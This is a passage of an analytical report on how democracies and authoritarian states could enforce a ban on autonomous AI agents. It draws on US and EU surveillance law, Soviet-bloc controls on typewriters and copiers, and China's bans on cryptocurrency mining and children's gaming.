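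## How far law limits enforcement in democracies

Police in a democracy would also have to find AI agents on private machines, and the argument for an authoritarian advantage assumes that constitutions and courts would restrict their search. They clearly would in some areas, since American and European judges have limited the licensing of publications and the bulk collection of personal records. But judges have left governments wide powers over dangerous technologies, banks and named suspects.

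### Code as protected speech

An American ban that required permission to publish agent software would face free-speech objections under the First Amendment. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who as a doctoral student wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed one, even for the academic paper describing the method.

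Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Licensing its publication was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it reaches anyone, and American courts rarely accept those. A licensing scheme can survive if officials decide within a short fixed time, a court can quickly review the decision, and the government has to prove its case there. The export rules failed this test because officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

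The Ninth Circuit later withdrew this opinion, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it is not binding. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* treats an earlier trial court ruling, also in Bernstein's favour, as the leading case on encryption and speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, agreed that source code is protected speech but set an easier test for the government. The government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court added that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech.

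Neither case settled whether a model's parameters are speech. Nobody reads parameters as text, so the comparison with equations is weaker, though a developer could argue that researchers share results by publishing them. Running an agent is further from speech than publishing one, so a judge would probably treat a ban on running agents as a limit on conduct. If so, the First Amendment would do little to protect people who run illegal agents. It would mostly protect their software suppliers, which would leave police with more users to find.

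### Searches and bulk records

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Police therefore generally need a warrant for these records. The Court refused to give the state "unrestricted access" to a carrier's location database (quoted in Root, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026).

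In June, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to a few hours of location data. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which makes a technology company hand over data on the phones that were near a place at a given time. The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether that warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The answer could matter for an AI ban because police might want a similar warrant to make an internet provider name every customer whose traffic looked like an AI agent's.

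The government can get other records more easily. *Carpenter* left in place a 1976 ruling, *United States v. Miller*, that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the bank's records about them. Records of chip sales and cloud bills are more like bank records than a map of someone's movements, so Congress could probably make companies keep them and hand them over without a warrant. Customers' own writing is better protected. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio required a warrant for emails stored with a provider, and judges would probably also require one for files and prompts on a rented server.

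Routine inspections without suspicion are harder to arrange. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four industries so closely regulated that inspectors could enter without a warrant: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress might try to add AI chip ownership to that list by requiring a licence. A court would be more likely to accept this for data centres than for someone with a few chips at home.

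### Federal law and state police

The US federal government cannot order state officials to enforce federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. Selling recreational cannabis is still a federal crime, but many states license shops that sell it openly, and the federal government has too few agents to close them all on its own. The FBI has roughly 13,000 agents for the whole country, while state and local forces employ more than 700,000 officers.

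If California refused to help enforce an AI ban, the federal government could offer it money, send federal agents or regulate companies directly. The refusal would barely weaken controls on Nvidia and on large data centres, because a few federal inspectors could run them. It would hinder the search for small users much more.

The American constitution lets states decline to help enforce federal law, but not every democracy does. Germany's Basic Law makes the states carry out most federal laws, so Hamburg's officials could not simply decline to help enforce the ban.

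### European rulings on data retention

A 2006 EU directive made telecommunications companies keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Companies had to store the records for six months to two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and has since rejected national laws that make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime.

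The Court has allowed exceptions, mostly since 2020. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe a scale on which more revealing data needs a more serious purpose:

| Data that companies keep on everyone | Purposes the Court has accepted |
|---|---|
| Names and other identity details of account holders | Any crime |
| IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection | Serious crime, for a limited time; since 2024 any crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |
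| All traffic and location data | A genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable |

To fight serious crime, governments can also require companies to keep traffic and location data on particular people or places. Some governments have applied these exceptions very broadly. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, cite a scholar who argues that France has made general retention the rule by asserting a threat to national security continuously since 1994. French courts have accepted this. Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign against retention, say that Denmark's national-security retention has also become permanent in practice, and that Belgium's supposedly targeted areas cover almost the entire country.

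The law may loosen further. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed in September 2026 letting governments require general retention of traffic and location data if companies kept each category so separate that nobody could build a picture of a person's private life. His opinion is not binding, and the judges had not yet ruled, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Szpunar also concluded that national courts may not temporarily keep a law in force if it is incompatible with EU law. A European police force could therefore lose a power on the day of a judgment, a risk Chinese police do not face.

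IP addresses would probably be the most useful of these records for enforcing an AI ban, because they help police trace an agent that has acted online. The Court also now treats them more leniently than any of the other records except account holders' identity details. Bulk traffic data would need a stronger justification. A government might argue that uncontrolled AI threatens national security, but no European court has ruled on that argument.

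### Powers that democracies already use

Democracies have accepted much harsher controls when they thought a technology dangerous enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapon design information is secret by default. Under this "born secret" doctrine, even a physicist who works out a bomb design without seeing a government document is not allowed to publish it.

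The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the American government used the act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether this kind of secrecy is compatible with the First Amendment. Congress could write a similar rule for some kinds of AI research. It would work best for methods known to a few laboratories, and it could not make secret what thousands of people have already downloaded.

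The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid publication of a patent application if publishing it could harm national security. The act covers only inventors who apply for patents, so an AI researcher could avoid it by not applying.

Bank reporting affects far more people. American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury and may not tell the customer they have done so. These reports require no warrant, and banks file more than four million of them a year. The system has lasted for decades in a country known for its distrust of government. Congress could probably impose a similar duty on chip dealers and cloud companies.

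Resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear plants since 1978. Regulators can also already demand a lot from AI companies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission didn't need a new AI law because it could use its ordinary power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, but it already knew which companies to question.

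### One firm in Shenzhen, Ohio and Hamburg

Suppose running an autonomous agent has become a crime everywhere. A firm of five people owns eight H100 chips and runs an open-weight model that buys concert tickets under many names, prices them and resells them without anyone approving the deals. The police would have almost no way to detect a cluster this small, so in all three places they would probably wait for a complaint.

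A ticket company notices that one buyer is faster than a human could be and gives the police the buyer's IP addresses. The table shows what could happen next. The rows on searches and appeals describe existing law, and the other two are partly inferences about how police would enforce a ban.

| | Shenzhen | Ohio | Hamburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the firm | Real-name records link its accounts and internet connection to people | A subpoena to the internet provider, without a judge; perhaps a bank's report | A request to the internet provider, if it still has the record |
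| Before a search | A warrant that the police issue themselves | A judge's warrant, based on probable cause | A judge's order, based on initial suspicion; prosecutors or police can act alone if waiting would endanger the evidence |
| Stopping the agent | Probably within a day of finding the firm | Probably within a few days | Probably within a few days |
| Appeal | A complaint to prosecutors about the search; a lawsuit against a regulator's order, which normally stays in force meanwhile | A motion to recover the machines or exclude the evidence; a jury trial; a constitutional challenge | A complaint to a higher court, then to the Constitutional Court |

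Chinese police would have the easiest start. Real-name registration might mislead them if the firm had bought other people's accounts, but its own internet connection would still be registered in someone's name. The filing system would not have covered the firm's agent, because the agent did not serve the public.

No US federal law requires internet providers to log who used which IP address, though police can order a provider to preserve the records it has. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so getting one might delay the FBI by a few hours. A firm in Ohio accused of breaking the ban could then argue that the ban violated its right to free speech. Under *Junger*, it would probably lose if the government had good evidence that autonomous AI agents caused harm. It would have a better chance if the police had broken the rules on searches, because the judge could exclude the evidence.

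Hamburg's police could lose the trail before they start investigating, because German internet providers keep IP records for only a few days, if at all, according to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill would make providers keep the records for three months, but it was still before parliament in mid-November. The Piratenpartei opposes the bill. Its statement *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) objects that police could find out who was behind an address on an initial suspicion alone, without a judge's approval. The statement also cites federal police figures from about 66,000 suspected child-abuse-image cases. Storing records for 14 days would have let investigators trace about 85% of the cases to a connection, and 26 days about 90%. The federal police caution that other crimes may differ, but with storage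 that long, Hamburg's police would probably have a good chance of tracing a connection if a ticket company complained within two weeks.

The bill gives a rough idea of what such a power costs the German state. The federal network regulator expects to need about 34 more staff, costing about €4.2 million a year, which is very little for a country of Germany's size. Political and legal delay has been a much greater burden. Parliament passed a broader retention law in 2015, but EU law and several court rulings blocked it (Nicolas 2026, *Bundesregierung*). Eleven years later, German police were still waiting for a replacement.

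### When the police have no suspect

Once the police have a name, the three systems differ by days at most. They differ much more if nobody complains and the police have to search for violators themselves.

Suppose that 6,000 of six million American businesses run illegal agents. Judges allow software to scan internet traffic for signs of them, and it correctly flags 95% of the guilty firms but also 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 5,700 guilty firms and about 60,000 innocent ones, so a flagged firm would have only a 9% chance of being guilty:

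5,700 / (5,700 + 59,940) ≈ 0.09

The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage, but 9% would probably be too low for a warrant. Investigators would need more evidence first, such as unusual payments or chip purchases. If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, both checks would flag about 5,415 guilty and 600 innocent firms, so 90% of the firms flagged twice would be guilty. Real checks would be less independent, because an innocent firm with a busy automated website might fail both.

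Chinese police could skip the second check and search all 65,640 firms. They would catch 285 more violators than the Americans, but would also raid about 59,000 more innocent businesses. They would need enough officers to carry out the searches, and even an authoritarian government might not think it worthwhile. But if a single hidden AI agent could cause a disaster, catching those 285 would matter a great deal.

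The American limits therefore restrict enforcement most when use of the banned AI is widespread, no one complains, and the government tolerates very few missed cases. These are the conditions that worry people who fear a police state. If governments enforced the ban mainly through companies and tips, warrants would cause only a small delay.

### Whether legal checks help the police

Courts and warrants slow enforcement, but some people argue that they also make it easier, because people are more willing to obey rules and report violations when they think the authorities are fair. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and about half of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they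 thought they were to get caught. But the offences were mostly everyday ones such as speeding and littering, the study relied on self-reports, and interviews cannot show that people obeyed the law because they saw the authorities as legitimate.

The judges in *Bernstein* cited a report in which encryption vendors said they were at the mercy of the export regulators and therefore reluctant to criticise the licensing process in public. This suggests that regulators with unlimited discretion may hear less from the people they regulate. An AI regulator would depend on engineers to come forward when a system started doing something it shouldn't, and engineers would have a reason to keep quiet if an official could ruin them at will.

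Surveillance can improve compliance too. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell after governments introduced data retention. The effect took at least a year to appear, then grew, and seemed to come from people's sense that they might be watched rather than from more arrests. If that result holds, an authoritarian state gets some obedience because its citizens know about the surveillance.

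Democratic approval of a ban does not guarantee that people will accept it. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment, with large majorities in Congress and the states, yet millions kept drinking until the country repealed the ban in 1933. An authoritarian government may have plenty of public trust, at least on matters its citizens also care about. Acceptance of an AI ban probably depends on whether people believe autonomous AI is dangerous, and open debate could persuade them either way.

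Governments can also pay people to report violations. Since 2010 an American programme for financial whistleblowers has paid out more than $2 billion, giving informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that regulators collect. China could offer the same rewards, but it would have more trouble convincing employees that reporting a well-connected laboratory was safe, because no independent court could protect them if the laboratory's friends in government objected. Legal checks would probably help enforcement most by protecting whistleblowers, since five people cannot easily run an illegal agent without at least one of them knowing enough to report it, though a hobbyist working alone has no colleagues who could.

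## Soviet-bloc controls on typewriters, copiers and computers

Communist governments in Eastern Europe spent decades looking for people who used ordinary machines for forbidden purposes, sometimes alone and at home. The same typewriter could produce a factory's accounts or a banned essay, much as the same computer can run a legal chatbot or an illegal agent. No independent court could delay the police, so these controls help show how much easier enforcement becomes without legal limits.

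### Tracing a page to a typewriter

No two typewriters print exactly alike, because letters wear down and sit slightly out of line. An examiner with a sample of a machine's type can therefore match it to an anonymous page. The magazine editor Sergo Mikoyan recalls in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that Soviet offices and shops had to give the KGB, the security police, a typed sheet from each machine they held. The KGB traced one illegal journal to a research institute in Moscow, where the director's secretary had let her son-in-law use her typewriter. He and his friends had made only a few dozen copies. Five or six young people went to jail for a year, and the secretary lost her job.

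Mikoyan knew of one typewriter that the KGB could not trace, and it was in his own home. An East German factory had given it to his father, a senior Soviet politician. It had presumably never passed through a Soviet shop or office, so the police had no sample of its typing. A smuggled chip would be missing from a register in the same way.

Romania extended the controls to every private owner on 28 April 1983, when citizens had to start registering their typewriters with the police, as Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported. The government said openly that it wanted to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets. Owners also had to supply a sample of the type. People with criminal records, or whom the police considered a danger to public order, could not own a typewriter. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983), issued ten days before the decree took effect,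 also listed new restrictions on copying machines.

Type samples worked best against a text that one person had typed and handed round. But banned texts often spread by retyping, a practice known as samizdat (Russian for "self-publishing"). Suppose a typist with carbon paper makes six legible copies at a time, and every reader does the same. After three rounds there are 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 copies, 216 of them made by the last 36 typists. If the police trace a seized copy, they will probably find one of those 36, who may never have met the author.

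### Copiers under guard

Copiers made retyping unnecessary, but Soviet law prohibited private ownership of copying machines and printing presses, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Every legal copier was therefore in an institution whose director was accountable for it.

Mikoyan dates the first special procedures for copiers to the early 1960s. *The materiality of secrets*, by the historian Asif Siddiqi (2023), describes how these procedures worked once copiers reached ordinary offices in the late 1970s. Each workplace had a First Department, a security office in direct contact with the KGB. Anyone who wanted a copy had to fill in a series of forms assuring the department that the document contained no secrets. Before national holidays, when officials feared that dissidents might slip into empty offices, the department covered and sealed each copier. Any sheet coming out would break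 the seal, which the staff checked after the holiday.

People often got round these rules. At one Soviet newspaper in 1987, six Xerox machines stood in a back office, and an official read each document before giving signed permission to copy it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes a visiting journalist who several times got copies made by smiling at the clerks, and staff who entered the locked room after hours. At Mikoyan's own institute, people bribed the printing staff to reproduce philosophy and a popular singer's lyrics. The bribes went up after the director found out and strictly forbade the practice.

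The KGB knew about the problem because its officers tested printing offices by trying to get in without a pass and use the machines. They often succeeded, and their superiors then reprimanded the office for its lack of vigilance. Even a powerful security service depended on thousands of clerks who gained little from guarding copiers and could earn money by letting people use them.

Offices gave up the seals only in the late 1980s. In January 1990 a deputy culture minister told a Soviet government newspaper that a private person could keep a copier at home, according to a translation published by the JPRS (1990), an American government service. But there were still few copiers to buy, and the deputy minister complained that even the Lenin Library in Moscow, the country's largest, did not have enough.

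### Personal computers

A personal computer with a printer could do the work of both a typewriter and a copier. In 1985 the Soviet government planned to put up to ten million computers in schools over the following decade. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* warned that the machines could seriously threaten the party's control, because word-processing software and a printer could "revolutionize" samizdat. Someone could type a banned book once and print as many copies as they had paper for.

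Soviet officials limited the danger mainly by keeping computers where somebody could watch the users, such as in classrooms and community centres. Price was also a major barrier. The Soviet-made Agat cost at least $3,600, when a typical worker earned about $2,500 a year, according to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*.

Office security staff were slower to adapt. Siddiqi found that for a time the First Departments kept sealing copiers and printers but ignored desktop computers, because a computer neither used nor produced paper. An employee could presumably have carried a banned book out on a floppy disk even when every printer in the building was sealed. The officers overlooked computers because they had spent decades protecting paper documents. Chinese regulators who have spent years checking what AI models write could similarly overlook what AI systems do.

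Poland was less strict about home computers than the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s, Poles with foreign currency could buy American Atari home computers in a chain of state-run shops, and a popular computer magazine, *Bajtek*, launched in 1985. The Soviet Union did not allow people to receive computers for personal use by international post until around the start of 1990. Poland had by far the larger underground press, and so more reason to worry about home printing, but its government still let the machines in.

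Western export controls kept computers scarce throughout the bloc. On 15 August 1989, the United States and its allies lifted their restrictions on machines in the class of IBM's AT, a business computer first sold in 1984 (COMPUTE!, *PC Glasnost*, 1989). American officials who supported the change argued that companies in Taiwan and Singapore were already selling fairly advanced computers to Soviet-bloc buyers, according to *Time*.

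### What the controls stopped

The controls slowed samizdat but did not suppress it. In January 1971 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, reported to the party leadership that more than 400 uncensored studies and articles on economics, politics and philosophy had appeared since 1965. In the memorandum, quoted in the Bukovsky Archive's *The Stalinist void*, he also noted that samizdat had moved from banned fiction towards political programmes. Catholic priests and nuns in Soviet Lithuania published 81 issues of a journal about religious persecution between 1972 and 1989. Foreign radio stations read many samizdat texts on air, so a few typed copies could reach a large audience.

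Imprisonment damaged the human-rights movement more than the rules on machines did. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, which recorded political arrests from 1968, reported the imprisonment of people who worked on it and kept publishing. But the state went on jailing, exiling and expelling activists, and by early 1980 the movement appeared close to extinction, according to Human Rights Watch. Apolitical rock groups, sports clubs and poetry circles kept multiplying, and their growth sped up sharply once Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed the pressure. By February 1989 the party newspaper *Pravda* counted 60,000 amateur associations.

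For about twenty years, the Soviet state kept uncensored publishing small enough to leave its power intact, but never came close to eliminating it. That was enough for censors, who could tolerate a few thousand readers of a forbidden essay. Whether the same level of enforcement would be enough for an AI ban depends on how much harm a single illegal agent could do.

### Poland after 1981

In Poland, a large part of the public wanted to break the rules. The government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, suspended the trade union Solidarity, which had about ten million members, and interned thousands of activists. Two months later, Solidarity's supporters in Warsaw launched an underground weekly, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*. It ran until 1989 and printed tens of thousands of copies of a typical issue, roughly a thousand times as many as the journal for which the young Muscovites were jailed. Underground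 publishers produced thousands of other titles during the decade.

Poland's underground printers relied on equipment that was hard for the police to register. In silk-screen printing, they pressed ink through a stencil on fabric stretched over a wooden frame, and they could make the frame and ink at home. Sympathisers abroad smuggled in duplicating machines. *Tygodnik Mazowsze* used several printing teams, so a police raid on one would not stop the issue from coming out. The police arrested printers and seized equipment for years, but other people took over the work.

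Like the Soviet Union, Poland had censors, secret police and obedient courts. But Solidarity's members had spent sixteen months organising and printing legally before the crackdown, and millions of people were willing to hide a printer or pass on a newspaper. In Mann's terms, the Polish state kept its despotic power but had lost much of its infrastructural power. An AI ban would meet resistance on this scale only if people cared about their agents as much as Poles cared about Solidarity, which seems unlikely. They might still ignore a ban they thought pointless, and most people would not report a neighbour for using an agent to file tax returns.

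### The cost to offices and science

Secrecy took up a lot of working time. The 1948 manual that governed Soviet offices came with nearly 30 pages of forms. In 1969, engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and had typists produce a 350-page report on it. A recent order had made all reports on foreign visits secret, so the First Department told the engineers to write it all out again by hand for typists with security clearance to retype. The department relented under pressure from the head of the enterprise and only stamped the back of every page. Siddiqi tells this story and cites the historian Mark Harrison, who compares such burdens to a tax on government business.

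The controls also harmed research, though nobody can say exactly how much. Mikoyan writes that needing permission to make copies hindered scholars. Soviet computers could seldom exchange data, partly because the telephone lines were poor, and Time reported that this held back the exchange of ideas on which computer science depends. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that officials' fear of computers restricted access to them. It also attributed part of the Soviet lag in computer-aided design to a late start. Western export controls and central planning also did harm. In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, the physicist František Janouch reports hearing several versions of a joke told in Moscow by the late 1980s, in which Japanese experts decided that Soviet electronics was permanently behind Japan's, rather than 15 or 20 years behind as they had thought.

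### The choice between control and technology

Some Western observers thought these costs would force communist governments to give up control. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a 1986 speech in Paris, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, argued that closed societies faced an "agonizing choice" because innovation depends on people who can use information freely. Their rulers could keep photocopiers locked up and fall further behind the West, or unlock them and lose control over what people read. Later that year at Harvard, in *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, he asked how a system that kept copiers under surveillance could exploit the personal computer.

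Others had already made the same point. Donald Shanor, a Columbia University journalism professor, described the problem in his 1985 book *Behind the Lines*, according to The New Republic. That year the Los Angeles Times discussed the views of Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, and noted that young independent programmers had written most of the innovative software sold by large American computer companies. A country that allowed computers only in supervised classrooms would produce few such programmers.

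Gorbachev did loosen control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. That fits Shultz's argument, but nationalism, debt and a failing economy also contributed to the collapse, and the controls on copiers were a small part of the country's troubles. China fits the argument much less well. In Paris, Shultz called its reforms a fascinating test of whether a closed society could open. China went on to put computers and phones in almost every home, and its rulers stayed in power by filtering the internet and tying accounts to real names. Mikoyan thought China had managed economic growth without political reform because it educated fewer people than the Soviet Union, but that explanation no longer works now that China has tens of millions of university students.

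Shultz did not foresee that connected computers would give the state new ways to watch people. Phone companies and social-media platforms can record what people write and when, which a typewriter does not do. Rulers can therefore allow a technology and still control it, as long as people use it through such intermediaries. A downloaded model on a private machine has no intermediary, so rulers again have some difficulty controlling how people use it.

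The dilemma also depends on competition. The Soviet Union fell behind by restricting computers because the West did not restrict its own. Under a global ban that everyone kept, no country would fall behind by giving up autonomous AI, and all of them could still use tool AI. But a government would feel the pressure Shultz described if it suspected others of cheating in secret, as the Soviet Union did on the 1972 biological weapons treaty.

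### Comparing typewriters with AI

The comparison comes out differently for AI chips and for model parameters.

| | Typewriters and copiers | AI chips | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable imprint | Each typewriter marked its pages | A chip can prove its identity, but its output carries no mark | A user can usually remove any mark |
| Number | Many typewriters; few copiers, nearly all in offices | Millions, mostly in large data centres | Unlimited copies |
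| Ease of copying | Days of retyping, or access to a guarded copier | Needs one of the world's most advanced factories | Hours on a fast connection |
| Scarce parts | Few for typewriters; copiers and computers partly depended on imports | Advanced processors and memory from a handful of firms | None for the file, though running it takes hardware |
| Economic value | Modest for typewriters, large for computers | Very large | Very large |

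Soviet copiers are the closest match for AI chips. Both are expensive machines that ordinary people cannot make, and most are in institutions that a regulator can hold responsible. Locked rooms, logs, seals and surprise tests all have equivalents in a data centre. The weaknesses are similar too, since a badly paid technician can take a bribe to run an unauthorised job, just as a clerk could take one to copy poetry. Chips are scarcer than copiers were, but most of their suppliers are in democracies, so the scarcity does not favour China.

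Model parameters are more like the banned text than the typewriter, and they are far easier to copy than samizdat was. A typist needed perhaps 30 hours to retype a 300-page book, while a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. But a model, unlike a samizdat page, can be used only with suitable hardware, so police who cannot remove the file from circulation may still be able to restrict the machines that run it.

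Investigators could trace an illegal typewritten leaflet to the machine that produced it by the imprint of the type. When an AI agent sends an email or books a ticket, nothing in the words shows which chip produced them. Investigators have to use network addresses and payments instead, and a careful user can disguise both. The location checks that American lawmakers want would identify a chip to an inspector who contacted it, but would not link the chip to anything it had done.

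Democracies have made printed pages traceable without registering the machines' owners. Many colour laser printers and copiers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the machine's serial number. Manufacturers adopted the dots to help governments catch counterfeiters, and few buyers knew about them until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, decoded one pattern in 2005. Democracies thus needed only the cooperation of a few manufacturers to get something similar to what Romania got by making every typewriter owner visit the police. They could try the same with chips, but not with AI models that people have already downloaded.

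Any state finds it harder to enforce controls on a technology that is economically valuable. Police files of typewriter type samples did most enterprises little harm. Computers were worth more, and the Soviet government was planning to distribute millions of them even as its security officers worried about them. A ban on autonomous AI would forbid a technology that China wants most of its economy to use by 2027, so Chinese officials would face many more requests for exemptions than a First Department did.

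### How long the advantage lasted

The Soviet Union controlled typewriters for decades, copiers for perhaps 25 years and personal computers for only about five. The controls on all three eased within a few years of one another because Gorbachev's government changed its policy, and the KGB might otherwise have kept them going for longer. The dates therefore reflect how long the leadership wanted to enforce the rules, and don't prove that control gets harder with each new technology. In Poland, however, the government failed to enforce its controls even when it still wanted to.

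This history suggests that authoritarian states have an advantage in enforcing a ban against small users, though not a large one for AI. No democracy tried to register every typewriter, so nobody can compare the results directly, but it is hard to imagine an elected government jailing students for a few dozen copies of a journal. The Soviet state also owned nearly all the copiers and employed nearly everyone who used them from the start, an advantage that today's autocracies lack. The Chinese government would have to control hundreds of millions of computers that private companies and households already own.

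The Soviet police also benefited because typewriters barely changed. One made in 1985 could produce about as many carbon copies as one made in 1965, so methods that worked in one decade still worked in the next. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall by a factor of more than three billion over twenty years. An authoritarian state might keep illegal agents rare for as long as they needed expensive chips. Once ordinary computers could run them well, its methods would probably stop working within years rather than decades.

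## Recent bans in authoritarian states: cryptocurrency mining, gaming and opium

Researchers have better numbers for three recent bans, two in China and one in Afghanistan, than for the Soviet ban on samizdat. Nobody knows what fraction of samizdat the KGB caught. Of the three recent bans, China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the most similar to a ban on autonomous AI, because it required people to switch off computers they owned.

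### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess numbers, and the network pays new bitcoins to whoever first guesses right. The usual unit of mining power is the exahash per second (EH/s), or 10^18 guesses a second. Like an AI data centre, a large mine has racks of chips in a big shed and a heavy electricity supply. China had more large mines than any other country until spring 2021, when the central government told the provinces to shut them down, citing financial stability and energy conservation.

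In the table below, the figures up to 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) and the centre's earlier releases. The figures after 2022 come from the data service Hashrate Index, in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's later updates of the same title (2026). The two organisations use different methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

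| Date | China's share of world mining | China's mining power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% | |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s |
| Summer 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

The ban cannot have caused the whole decline, since China's share was already falling before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). The share of zero is also hard to believe. The Cambridge centre locates miners through the pools in which they combine their computing power, and miners can disguise where they are. The centre thinks it unlikely that anyone could have rebuilt 30 EH/s at secret sites within a month. Many Chinese miners probably never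 stopped, and hid their location until they felt safer.

The network's total computing power is better evidence, because analysts can estimate it without knowing where the miners are. It fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and recovered to 194 EH/s by late December, still slightly below its level before the ban. So the Chinese government did shut down a huge number of machines within weeks, but many of them then went abroad. A global AI ban would leave owners no legal country to move to, so more of them might stay and hide.

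China's share of mining fell by about three quarters between April 2021 and the summer of 2026, but mining machines got much faster, so its illegal miners probably now make more guesses per second than its legal ones did in early 2021. Their machines would draw two to three gigawatts if they need 17 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, the range from modern to nearly obsolete equipment. That is about as much electricity as three or four million H100s use. If the danger from illegal AI depends on violators' total computing power, a fall in their share does not show that the danger has fallen.

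Raids still have some effect. Officials in Xinjiang shut down mines in December 2025, and China's mining power fell from 145 to 125 EH/s by early 2026, according to Hashrate Index's figures and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Philpot thinks operators mostly relocated rather than quit. Mining power in China has drifted down since then, but the raids probably don't explain the later decline. The bitcoin price had halved, miners everywhere were switching off old machines, and China's share of global mining power rose slightly, from 11.7% to 12.2%.

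There is little evidence on why local officials tolerate the mining, and most of it concerns electricity. Miners are exploiting cheap power and a boom in data-centre construction in some energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* explains that Xinjiang has power it cannot send to other provinces. An official who closes a mine there loses a paying customer for electricity that nobody else can buy, and gains nothing locally.

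In 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao Yi, the former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had given a cryptocurrency mining company subsidies and a secure power supply, and had subordinates falsify statistics to hide its electricity use, which was reportedly about a tenth of the city's total. Most of this happened before the 2021 ban, when the central government only discouraged mining, but the case shows how a city government could keep a very large computing site out of the figures Beijing received.

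Beijing also did not restrict the production of mining machines, an obvious chokepoint for enforcing its ban on cryptocurrency mining. Chinese companies make most of the world's mining machines, and they could still produce and export them under the ban. An AI ban that tracked new chips from the factory could be enforced more effectively.

### Limits on children's gaming

China limits how long minors may play online games, and game companies have to enforce the limits by checking players' real names and ages. Rules from 2019 allowed under-18s an hour and a half a day, or three hours on holidays. In August 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only.

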